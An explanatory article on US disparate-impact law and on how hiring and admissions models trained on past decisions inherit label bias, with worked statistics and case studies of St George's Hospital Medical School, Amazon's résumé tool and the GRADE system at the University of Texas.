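# Disparate impact and machine learning in hiring and admissions: why past discrimination is hard to remove from training data

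## The disparate-impact test and how a screening model learns

Under the disparate-impact doctrine in United States discrimination law, an employer can be liable for a selection practice that looks neutral, such as a test or a diploma requirement, if the practice disadvantages one race or sex more than another and the employer cannot justify it. Liability does not require proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971, decades before employers could buy software that ranks applicants. The doctrine matters for such software because a program has no motives for a court to examine, and the people who install it usually only want to review applications faster.

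Much of this software relies on machine learning. A developer gives a computer the records of past applicants and the recruiters' decisions on them, and the computer finds a pattern that separates the hired from the rejected. The software then scores new applicants by how well they fit the pattern. If the recruiters were prejudiced, the pattern probably contains some of their prejudice. Universities that train models on old admissions decisions face the same technical problem, although different statutes govern admissions and leave applicants less room for a disparate-impact claim.

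A hypothetical employer receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and hires 300 of the men and 150 of the women.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The main federal statute on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to help administer it. Section 2000e-2(a) forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin" (EEOC, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, 1964, with later amendments). Lawyers call these protected traits. Treating a person differently because of a protected trait, such as turning a woman down because she is a woman, is disparate treatment. In 1964 it was unclear whether the statute also covered an employer who applied one rule to everybody, when the rule happened to exclude far more Black applicants than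 white ones.

*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* settled the point, and its facts include both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The disparate treatment was open. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, the Justice Department's submission to the Supreme Court, Griswold, Leonard and colleagues (1970) described a North Carolina steam station where Duke Power employed Black workers only in the Labor Department. The best jobs in that department paid less than the worst jobs in the four departments staffed by whites.

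The lawsuit was about the job requirements the company imposed as it gave up open segregation. According to the Court, Duke Power had required a high-school education since 1955 for any job above the Labor Department. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it extended the requirement to labourers who wanted to transfer out. It also began requiring new employees to pass two commercial tests, of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. Employees without a diploma could soon qualify for transfer by passing the same tests. The pass mark was the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

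None of these requirements mentioned race. But Griswold and colleagues cited 1960 census figures showing that 34.6% of white men over 25 had completed twelve years of school, compared with 12.8% of non-white men. The tests were a substitute for a diploma, and the company's own expert conceded that they did not measure anyone's capacity to do particular jobs at the plant. White employees without diplomas, who had started before the rule, were doing the supposedly demanding jobs satisfactorily and winning promotion.

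The court of appeals found no racial purpose behind the diploma rule and upheld it for workers hired after it took effect. On March 8, 1971, the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. *Toward a Definitive History of Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (Garrow, 2014) traces how Chief Justice Warren Burger came to write that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Good intentions were no defence, and the employer had to show that the requirement bore a manifest relationship to the job, which Duke Power could not do. Disparate impact refers to a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on one protected group and lacks sufficient justification.

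Duke Power's history of segregation mattered in *Griggs*. When a lawyer for the Chamber of Commerce defended the employer's right to set educational standards, Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that the company was "not writing on a clean slate". Garrow reports that Burger told the justices' private conference he would have had no trouble ruling for the company if there had been no past discrimination. His opinion condemned neutral practices that "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination, an idea that lower courts had developed in cases about seniority rules. (The Court later limited this idea for seniority systems, holding in 1977 that a legitimate one does not become unlawful merely because it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act.) This is the part of *Griggs* closest to the problem with training data. However, the current statute requires a practice, a disparity and a lack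 of justification, so a plaintiff today need not prove any history of prejudice.

### Three steps, and who has to prove what

Congress wrote the test into Title VII only in 1991, after disagreeing with the Supreme Court over the burden of proof. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court held that an employer had only to produce some evidence of a business justification, while the burden of persuading the court stayed with the plaintiff. Congress overrode that holding but kept the case's requirement that plaintiffs identify the specific practice that caused the disparity, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that is otherwise hostile to the doctrine.

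The key word in section 2000e-2(k) is "demonstrates", which the statute defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. A party that must demonstrate something has to present evidence of it and convince the court, and loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The plaintiff must first demonstrate that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. Comparing the workforce with the population is not enough. Suppose the employer in the example put its 2,000 applicants through a résumé screen and then an interview. If men and women passed the screen at equal rates and the whole gap arose at the interview, the plaintiff would need to challenge the interview. If the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the plaintiff may challenge the whole process as a single practice. This exception might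 matter for a model that combines hundreds of pieces of information into one number.

If the plaintiff succeeds, the burden moves to the employer, who must show that the practice is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity. The statute does not define either phrase, and courts have differed over how necessary a practice must be. The employer can avoid this step by showing that the practice did not cause the disparity.

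If the employer justifies the practice, the burden returns to the plaintiff, who can still win by showing that an alternative practice exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Congress left the definition of an alternative to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. An appeals court had said a few months after *Griggs* that no other practice should be available that would serve the business purpose at least equally well "with a lesser differential racial impact". In the running example, the alternative might be a structured interview that selects equally good workers and results in 230 women being hired instead of 150.

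Business necessity is a defence to a disparate-impact claim but, under section 2000e-2(k)(2), not to a claim of intentional discrimination. An employer who turned women away on purpose could not argue that the business required it.

### How large a disparity?

Section 2000e-2(k) sets no numerical threshold for when a difference in selection rates is large enough to matter, so agencies and courts have had to devise their own tests, and they mostly use two.

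The better known is the four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, and which the National Law Review reports the EEOC now plans to rescind. In the version printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), one takes the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group and checks whether it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. The employer in the example hired 30% of the men and 15% of the women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.5, well short of 0.8. (The census figures in *Griggs* give about 0.37 for the diploma requirement, though those figures describe the whole country and not the people who wanted jobs at the plant.)

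Enforcement agencies use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. It is not the legal definition of disparate impact. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.

That qualification leads to the other measure, which deals with luck. Even an employer who drew names from a hat would rarely hire exactly as many women as men. So one works out how far the actual result lies from the result that a blind draw would give on average, and expresses the distance in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much such draws vary. In the example, 450 of 2,000 applicants got jobs. With equal numbers of men and women applying, a blind draw would pick 225 women on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.3. The employer hired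 150 women, a shortfall of 75, and 75 divided by 9.3 is about eight. The same answer comes from the selection rates directly:

$$z = \frac{p_m - p_w}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}} = \frac{0.30-0.15}{\sqrt{0.225 \times 0.775 \times 0.002}} \approx 8.0$$

Here $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the rates for men and women, $p$ is the rate for all applicants, and $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of male and female applicants.

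In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand jurors, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as reason to doubt that it arose by chance. Later that year, the Court applied the same test to hiring. Chance alone produces a gap of at least two standard deviations about one time in twenty, and a gap of at least eight less than once in a trillion.

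The two measures can easily disagree, as a few variations on the example show.

| Applicants (men, women) | Hired (men, women) | Impact ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 300 and 150 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 20 and 20 | 6 and 3 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 300 and 240 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | 30,000 and 29,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 |

The same halved rate could easily be due to chance if there were only twenty applicants of each sex. With a hundred thousand of each, a difference of one percentage point is almost certainly not due to chance, though it may be too small to matter. An employer who treats 0.8 as a safe harbour may learn most from the row with 240 women, where the hiring just passes the four-fifths rule but a statistician would still reject chance as the explanation.

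Neither figure shows why the gap exists. A gap of eight standard deviations would be as consistent with prejudiced interviewers as with a real difference in prior experience between the men and women.

### How a screening model learns

Suppose the employer wants software to screen the next 2,000 applicants and has kept the records of the first 2,000. The standard technique is supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples that already have answers. Each record contains features, which are the information about an applicant that the model takes as input, such as years of experience, degree, test results and perhaps the words on the résumé. Each record also contains a recorded label, which is the outcome stored in the data, in this case "hired" or "rejected".

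Someone has to choose that label. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), a statement to the EEOC by a computing researcher and a lawyer, stresses that a computer can't use the term "good applicant" until a person defines it as something measurable. Past hiring decisions are a tempting choice because the employer already has them for everyone who applied.

Before training, the developer sets aside some records, say 400 of them, made up of 200 men and 200 women, of whom the employer hired 60 and 30. The other 1,600 go to the computer. A simple and common kind of model, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1. With two features, years of relevant experience ($x_1$) and possession of a relevant degree ($x_2$, either 1 or 0), the formula is:

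$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}}$$

Suppose that at some point in training the constant $b$ is −3, the weight on each year of experience is 0.2 and the weight on the degree is 1. An applicant with a degree and five years of experience gets a score of 0.27. If the record shows that the employer rejected this person, the score was fairly accurate, and the usual penalty formula gives a small error of 0.31. If the employer hired the person, the error is 1.31. Training adds up these errors over all 1,600 records, shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling. Larger models may have millions of weights and much more complicated formulas, but they learn from labelled records in much the same way.

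A score of 0.27 means that the employer's past recruiters hired an estimated 27% of applicants with similar features. It does not measure the applicant's chance of being good at the job.

The employer turns scores into decisions by choosing a cutoff and passing everyone above it. The choice of cutoff can change the ratio of women's to men's selection rates. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and the top 450 applicants are 300 men and 150 women, a ratio of 0.5. A lower cutoff on the same scores might pass 600 men and 400 women, a ratio of 0.67, and a very high one might pass 50 men and 15 women, a ratio of 0.3. An employer who uses the model to choose people for a first telephone call could therefore do much better on the four-fifths rule than one who uses it to choose finalists.

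A flexible enough model can more or less memorise its training examples and still be useless on anyone new, so the developer tests it on the 400 records set aside before training and counts how often its decisions match the recorded labels. A high match rate means that the model has learned something general about how the employer chose.

But the held-out labels came from the same recruiters as the training labels. A model that reproduced every one of their decisions would select 60 of the 200 men and 30 of the 200 women, for an impact ratio of 0.5, and would score 100% on the test. If the women were in fact as well qualified as the men, a better model might select 60 of each. But only 30 women in the held-out records are labeled "hired", so at least 30 of that model's selections would count as mistakes. Its accuracy could not exceed 92.5%, and the fairer model would therefore score lower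 on the developer's test than the one that copied the recruiters.

The ordinary checks of machine learning do not protect against past discrimination in the training data, because they all treat the recorded label as the right answer. Barocas and Selbst give the example of an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges. A computer trained on those decisions may learn to do the same, and it cannot detect that the rejections were unfair. *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a longer article by Barocas and Selbst (2016), argues that cleaning the records before training may not be simple, because developers often have no clear way to remove the influence of deliberate past discrimination from the data it produced.

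## How past prejudice enters hiring and admissions records

Removing prejudice from hiring records first requires working out how much of the gap between groups came from prejudice. If an employer hired 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, its recruiters may have marked women down, but other causes could have produced the same figures. A correction that suits one cause can do harm if the gap had a different cause.

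### Label bias and four other sources of disparity

The label recorded in an employer's files may differ from the true label, which is the outcome an unprejudiced assessment would have given. The true label is usually not recorded. Label bias is a systematic gap between the two that differs by group.

Suppose the recruiters hired every qualified man but turned away half of the qualified women. Now take a set of applicants with similar experience and degrees, of whom 60% are qualified, men and women alike. The records will show that the employer hired 60% of the men in this set and 30% of the women. If $q(x)$ is the share of applicants with features $x$ who are qualified, and $r$ is the share of qualified women whom the recruiters turn away, then

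$$P(\text{recorded as hired} \mid x, \text{woman}) = q(x)\,(1-r)$$

More data does not help. With ten times as many records from the same recruiters, a model would settle more firmly on 30%.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) uses "label bias" more broadly, for any training label that systematically departs from the outcome of interest. That would include a badly chosen target, which is worth keeping separate because it has a different remedy. Barocas and Selbst separate the two in a taxonomy that follows the steps of building a model. One of their examples of label bias is an employer who rates disabled workers below colleagues who perform no better. A model trained on those appraisals will treat disability, and anything correlated with it, as a sign of poor work.

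An unrepresentative sample can mislead a model even if every label is correct. Suppose a company has only a few older employees in some job, and the good ones have different credentials from the good younger ones. The model will mostly learn which credentials distinguish good younger workers, so it will undervalue older applicants. More data on older workers would help in this case.

The target is what the employer asks the model to predict. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to be poorer and to live further from work, traffic and unreliable trains will make them late more often. The attendance records may be accurate, but the model may still rank these people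 below punctual colleagues who do the job less well.

Features can also describe one group less well than another. Many employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so judging by reputation underrates more of their capable candidates. Barocas and Selbst point out that employers may know this and still rely on reputation because checking it is free, while assessing each applicant more closely costs money.

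Finally, the difference between groups may be real. The software company Evolv found that how far employees lived from work was one of the best predictors of how soon they would quit. Because American cities are racially segregated, distance from a given workplace can also predict race well. Evolv left distance out of its tool for that reason, although Barocas and Selbst say that other companies used it. The disparity would remain even if the labels, the sample and the target were all sound. Barocas and Selbst call such models "too good", as opposed to "not good enough". The gap in high-school completion in *Griggs* was also real.

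(Their taxonomy also has a place for deliberate discrimination, where an employer looks for an innocent-seeming feature that happens to exclude the people he dislikes. They think this is rarer, because intentional discrimination is already hard to prove without the help of elaborate software.)

One set of records can easily contain several of these problems at once. In the running example, prejudice might account for 90 of the 150 "missing" women and a real difference in experience for the other 60, but a different split would produce the same totals.

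### St George's Hospital Medical School

An unusually well-documented case of label bias comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1980s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed. The screening of written forms therefore decided most applicants' chances, and it took a great deal of staff time. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of the assessors who read applications, began writing a program to do this screening. He hoped it would be faster and more consistent than the assessors.

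Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, wrote a scoring program to match, and kept adjusting it. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90 to 95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as a rate of agreement, from a year in which the program and the human assessors both graded the applicants. The two measures differ, because a correlation describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together and can be high even if one set is consistently harsher. The school was satisfied with the result, and by 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

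The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost an average of three points because of their sex.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this by accident in November 1986, when he passed an open office door and saw an administrator entering applications. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter one applicant as a white man and then change the applicant to a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, and higher scores were worse. The administrator explained that the white man would get an interview and the non-white woman would not. The difference of 18 fits the penalties of 15 and three, although IEEE Spectrum says they were subtracted and Collier's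 account implies that the program added them.

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race. The commission chose not to issue a formal notice against the school. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

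Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program added no prejudice of its own and only reproduced that of the selectors. Franglen had said much the same to an internal review, explaining that the rules on names and birthplaces came from data on earlier admissions. The program's close match with the panel supports this conclusion, though a high overall correlation would not show whether the panel's own penalty for a foreign name was worth 15 points rather than 10 or 20. Lowry and Macpherson also address the most obvious innocent explanation, that the selectors were worried about applicants' English, by pointing out that everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of the language.

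St George's actually had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, since schools that relied entirely on human judgment may have discriminated more and left nothing to inspect. (They also note that such percentages reveal little unless one knows how many people from each group applied, which nobody had recorded.)

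The case has limits as a precedent for hiring software. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the school's old files as training data, but Franglen did the fitting by hand, and anyone who read the program could have found the penalties. At least one junior administrator knew about them and raised the matter in 1984, and Collier reports that his manager told him to keep it confidential. The case also fell under British law. Under American law, a rule that marks someone down for being a woman would be disparate treatment, so nobody would need a disparate-impact claim to challenge it. A model trained on the same decisions without race or sex as inputs would be a harder case.

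### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting software is probably the most famous example of a model that learned prejudice from old records, but the evidence that it did so is weaker than its fame suggests. The public account comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

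In 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh reportedly began work on programs that would give job candidates one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to ignore these terms but could not be sure that other terms would not produce the same bias. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

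Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. It did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Amazon's models may well have copied prejudiced recruiters, as is commonly inferred, but Dastin does not report what outcome the models were trained to predict. If the outcome was whether Amazon had hired the person, prejudice could have entered through the labels. If the models instead selected people who resembled Amazon's past applicants, the scarcity of women among those applicants could have biased the models against women without any prejudiced decision.

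If the models were predicting hiring decisions, something besides a shortage of female applicants must have linked the word "women's" to rejection. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications had applied, and Amazon had hired 20% of each group. The word would not have helped predict who got hired, however rarely it appeared.

Isley and colleagues suggest what it could have been, other than prejudice. Suppose the labels are entirely fair, and that success in some job depends partly on a kind of experience that the model's features do not capture. Of the people with this experience, 60% would do well in the job, compared with 20% of those without it. Suppose also that 40% of ordinary applicants have the experience, but only 20% of those with "women's" on their résumés. The share of each group who would do well is then:

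$$\text{without the word: } 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.36$$
$$\text{with the word: } 0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

If a model's features leave out the experience, the model will use the word as a proxy for it and score the chess captain eight points lower. The penalty would disappear if the developers added the experience to the features, because the word would then no longer help predict the outcome.

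For linear models, which add up weighted features, Isley and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a set of applications and produce a male-sounding and a female-sounding copy of each. If $s_j$ is the average amount by which feature $j$ changes between the two copies (male minus female), and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the model gives that feature, the average advantage of sounding male is

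$$\text{bias} = \sum_j s_j\,\alpha_j$$

Prejudiced labels or a gap in the features can push the weight on "women's" below zero, and the formula uses the weight in the same way whatever the cause. Such a gap can also work against men, and the researchers suspect that it did so slightly in their own admissions data.

Chance could also explain the penalties. Amazon's models often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said the results were almost random by the end. Models with 50,000 terms and few women's résumés to learn from could easily attach a meaningless penalty to a rare word. However, the sources described how the models treated a word, two colleges and a set of verbs, and each case disadvantaged women, which makes pure chance less likely.

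The right way to repair such a tool depends on what caused the penalty. If the cause was missing information, more detailed features would shrink the penalty, while changing the labels would introduce new errors. If the cause was a recruiter's prejudice, changing the labels would make sense, and more detailed features would leave most of the recruiter's influence in place. The Reuters account does not show which problem Amazon had.

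### GRADE at the University of Texas

Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) trained GRADE, a logistic regression model that scored applicants to the computer science PhD programme at the University of Texas at Austin, on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012. Each was labelled with the committee's decision to admit or reject. In 2013, the department used the model to sort 588 new applicants. Reviewers read the applications in the middle of the ranking in full and only had to check the model's scores for those at the top and bottom.

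When Waters and Miikkulainen added gender, ethnicity and national origin to the features, the model gave all of them zero weight. They took this as a sign that the admissions committee admitted people on academic merit.

That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. GRADE's training procedure penalized nonzero weights, so a feature received one only if it improved the predictions by more than the penalty. Of 427 features, 58 ended up with nonzero weights. A zero weight on gender means that gender improved the predictions too little once the other features were in the model. This could happen if the committee ignored gender, if other features already carried its effect, or if the effect was real but too small to detect in 1,467 records.

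One of GRADE's most influential features may have carried past prejudice into its scores. For each university, the model used a cautious estimate of how often the committee had admitted its graduates. Suppose the estimate for any unfamiliar college starts at 10%, weighted as if the committee had already admitted one of ten applicants. If the committee then rejects 20 applicants from a women's college, the estimate for that college falls to 1 in 30, or about 3%. The next graduate of that college would be at a disadvantage even if the model didn't use her gender. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed made a similar point about women's colleges, historically Black universities and the wording of recommendation letters.

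But the critics had no evidence that this had happened at Texas. The committee may have turned those graduates down for good reasons, or there may have been very few of them. Comparing scores between groups would have been a start, and Manish Raghavan, a Cornell researcher who studies bias in algorithms, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody appeared to have done so. GRADE did learn to imitate a particular committee, including any prejudices it had.

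The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 and announced this in December, after graduate students had criticised the system on Twitter, according to Texas Standard. In a tweet preserved by the AI Incident Database, the department cited the system's potential to encode bias as a reason for stopping, but a university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that it had become too hard to maintain.

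### Why held-out tests miss label bias

In the running example, a model that copied the recruiters scored higher on the 400 held-out records than a fairer model did. The table also shows how both models score against the true labels if prejudiced recruiters hired 30 of the 200 women and rejected another 30 who deserved the job.

| | Copying model | Fair model |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women selected | 60 and 30 | 60 and 60 |
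| Match with recorded labels | 100% | 92.5% |
| Match with true labels | 92.5% | 100% |
| "Rejected" women whom the model selects | 0 of 170 | 30 of 170 |
| Deserving women whom the model turns down | 30 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Nobody recorded who deserved the job, so the developer cannot calculate how often the predictions match the true labels or how many deserving women were turned down. The copying model scores better on every measure the developer can calculate from the recorded labels.

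The same is true of some checks for unfairness. A common one compares a model's error rates for men and women. The copying model makes no recorded errors for either sex, so it passes. The fair model appears to select 30 unqualified women and no unqualified men, so an auditor who trusted the labels would report a bias in favour of women. Checking whether the scores are accurate as probabilities also misses the bias. If recruiters turned away half of the qualified women, a model might give certain women a score of 0.3, and this would match the held-out records, in which the employer hired 30% of them.

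An auditor can still see that the copying model selects women at half the rate of men, since selection rates do not depend on the labels. But the auditor cannot identify the cause of the disparity from those rates alone. Held-out tests are more useful for some of the other problems. For instance, if the features describe older applicants poorly but the labels are right, the model will make more mistakes on older applicants, and the developer will notice if the test includes enough of them.

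Franglen's comparison in 1979 was an early version of a held-out test, and the program passed because it reproduced the selectors' preferences. Removing the penalties would hardly have changed the result. If the penalties caused 60 people a year to lose interviews to 60 others, a program without them would have made the same decision as the real one on 1,880 of 2,000 applicants, or 94%. A school looking only at overall agreement with its selectors could have had trouble telling the two programs apart, and would probably have preferred the discriminatory one.

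In 2013, GRADE correctly predicted the committee's decision for 87.1% of applicants. Waters and Miikkulainen admit that this figure is not very meaningful, since rejecting everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. The reviewers could also see GRADE's scores while they worked, and for most files they simply checked the score and agreed with it, so some of the match may reflect the model's influence on the committee. They expected to have more labelled data each year as the committee evaluated new applicants, and a later version trained on those decisions would have learned partly from GRADE's own scores.

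Steve Rolston, who chaired the physics department at the University of Maryland, explained the difficulty to Inside Higher Ed by comparing admissions with software that finds dogs in photographs. Someone can check the software's results by looking at the photographs, but there is no obvious correct answer to check an applicant's rejection against.

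## Why the records do not show what fair decisions would have been

To remove prejudice from old hiring decisions, a developer needs to know something about what unprejudiced recruiters would have decided. The records contain only what the actual recruiters decided. The developer can't always infer the fair decisions from them, because quite different histories can produce exactly the same records.

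### Three histories behind the same records

The employer in the running example hired 300 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. This could have happened in at least three ways.

In history A, 300 men and 300 women were qualified. The recruiters hired all the qualified men but, out of prejudice, rejected 150 of the qualified women.

In history B, 300 men and 150 women were qualified, and the recruiters hired exactly those people. There was no prejudice.

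In history C, 225 men and 225 women were qualified. The recruiters rejected 75 of the qualified women and hired 75 unqualified men instead. If the employer had a fixed number of jobs to fill, history C may be more realistic than history A, since a job refused to a woman usually goes to somebody else.

| History | Qualified men and women | Wrong labels in the records | Impact ratio if decisions had been fair |
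|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 and 300 | 150 women marked "rejected" | 1.0 |
| B | 300 and 150 | None | 0.5 |
| C | 225 and 225 | 75 women marked "rejected", 75 men marked "hired" | 1.0 |

A cleaning program takes in records and outputs corrected ones. If all three histories leave the same records, the program must produce the same output for all three, and that output can be right for at most one. Relabelling 150 women as "hired" might correct the records in history A, but in history B it would mark 150 unqualified women as qualified. Improving the program would not solve this, because its input would still be the same.

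This argument holds only if the two histories can produce records that match in every detail, not only in their totals, and they can. Suppose 500 men and 500 women had a relevant degree, and the employer hired 240 of those men and 120 of those women. In history A, the women with degrees were as well qualified as the men with degrees, and prejudice halved their chances. In history B, fewer of the women than the men had some kind of experience that the job required but the application form did not ask about. Splitting the applicants further, for instance by test results, would create smaller groups in which the same two explanations are possible.

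Training a fairer model may not require the true labels. It could be enough to know how often the recruiters made mistakes about each kind of applicant, without knowing which applicants they misjudged. But those error rates also differ between the histories. A developer could instead aim for equal selection rates, which would produce the right impact ratio in histories A and C but would override a real difference in qualifications in history B. Equal selection rates are therefore a choice about what outcome to want, and aiming for them doesn't reveal what the recruiters did wrong.

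Job performance might seem to settle who was qualified, but the employer has observed it only for the 450 people it hired.

### One equation and three unknowns

The example is a case of a general problem. For any group $g$, let $t_g$ be the share of applicants who are qualified, $m_g$ the share of qualified applicants whom the recruiters reject, and $f_g$ the share of unqualified applicants whom they hire. The hiring rate in the records is then

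$$r_g = t_g(1-m_g) + (1-t_g)f_g$$

The women's rate of 0.15 comes out the same in each history:

$$\text{A: } 0.30 \times (1 - 0.5) \qquad \text{B: } 0.15 \times (1-0) \qquad \text{C: } 0.225 \times (1 - \tfrac{1}{3})$$

In all three, $f_g$ is zero for women. For men it is zero in A and B, and about 0.097 in C, where 75 of the 775 unqualified men got jobs.

The records give the hiring rate $r_g$ but not the three unknowns on the other side of the equation. Without further assumptions, a hiring rate of 15% is compatible with any number of the 1,000 women being qualified, from none to all. More detailed features allow a separate equation for each kind of applicant, but each new equation adds three new unknowns.

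Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable if no amount of data of the given kind could determine it. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a system in which developers write a short program to express their assumptions about how bias entered the data. If the system has to learn both the size of the bias and the fair model from biased labels, the best model is unidentifiable, because more than one model fits equally well. Stricter assumptions can help, such as the paper's example that the labels are always correct for the group that suffers no bias.

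In the example, assuming that the men's labels are correct would rule out history C but not A or B. If the developer also assumes that men and women were equally qualified and that the recruiters hired no unqualified women, the equation has one solution, history A, in which the recruiters rejected half of the qualified women. But this solution depends on the assumption of equal qualifications, and A and B differ on whether that assumption is true.

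### Prejudice that the equation leaves out

The equation treats an employer's recruiters as one decision-maker with fixed error rates. Real recruiters differ, and their differences can be informative if the employer has recorded who read each application. Suppose two recruiters each read randomly assigned applications from 500 men and 500 women. Each hired 150 men, but the first hired 100 women and the second hired 50. The two groups of women should contain about the same number of qualified applicants, so at least one recruiter judged women badly. If each group contained 100 qualified women, the second recruiter made all the mistakes. If each contained 150, both recruiters turned away qualified women, and the first, who looks fair by comparison, missed a third of them.

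Some prejudice affects applicants before any recruiter or admissions officer sees them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of college applicants who need letters from their high-school teachers. If the teachers are racially biased, Black applicants will have weaker letters on average, and an admissions officer who reads every letter in good faith will still reject some people who should have been admitted.

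This makes it less clear what the true label should be. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas distinguishes two things missing from the data: an objective assessment of the applicant, and how she would have performed if nobody had discriminated against her. In history B, the recruiters assessed everyone correctly, but fewer women may have been qualified because earlier employers had refused to train them. The labels would then be accurate assessments of the applicants but still reflect the effects of discrimination. Correcting for that would mean estimating how women would have done in careers they never had.

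Prejudice can also keep people from applying. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) cites Gary Becker's point that workers may be able to avoid prejudiced employers if there are only a few of them. The best-qualified women probably have the most alternatives, so they may be the first to go elsewhere. The women who still apply would be weaker on average, and the records would look like history B even though the employer's reputation for prejudice had caused the gap. Relabelling the records would not help the women who stayed away, because the data do not include them.

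### How strong is Barocas and Selbst's claim?

Barocas and Selbst write that when data result from past intentional discrimination, there is "frequently no obvious method" of adjusting them to remove its influence. This claim is weaker than saying that removal is impossible, since it allows for exceptions and for methods that exist but are not obvious.

The three histories support the claim that no method can recover the true labels from the records alone, without assumptions about how the recruiters went wrong. A developer can still make such assumptions or look for evidence elsewhere. Isley and colleagues criticise earlier ways of correcting labels for relying on strong assumptions that may not hold in practice. Their own experiment also illustrates how hard it is to check whether a correction has worked. They started with the scores that admissions officers had given 1,112 applicants to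 a master's programme and treated these as the true labels. They then added prejudice by raising men's scores and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average. They could measure how far a model departed from the true labels because they had decided what those labels were.

### Correspondence experiments

Testing recruiters is the most direct way to get evidence that the records lack. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are alike except for signs of a protected trait, usually the applicant's name.

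In the best-known résumé experiment, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They adapted real job seekers' résumés, sorted them into stronger and weaker ones, and usually sent each employer two of each. They randomly gave one résumé of each quality a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Résumés with white names led to callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience did.

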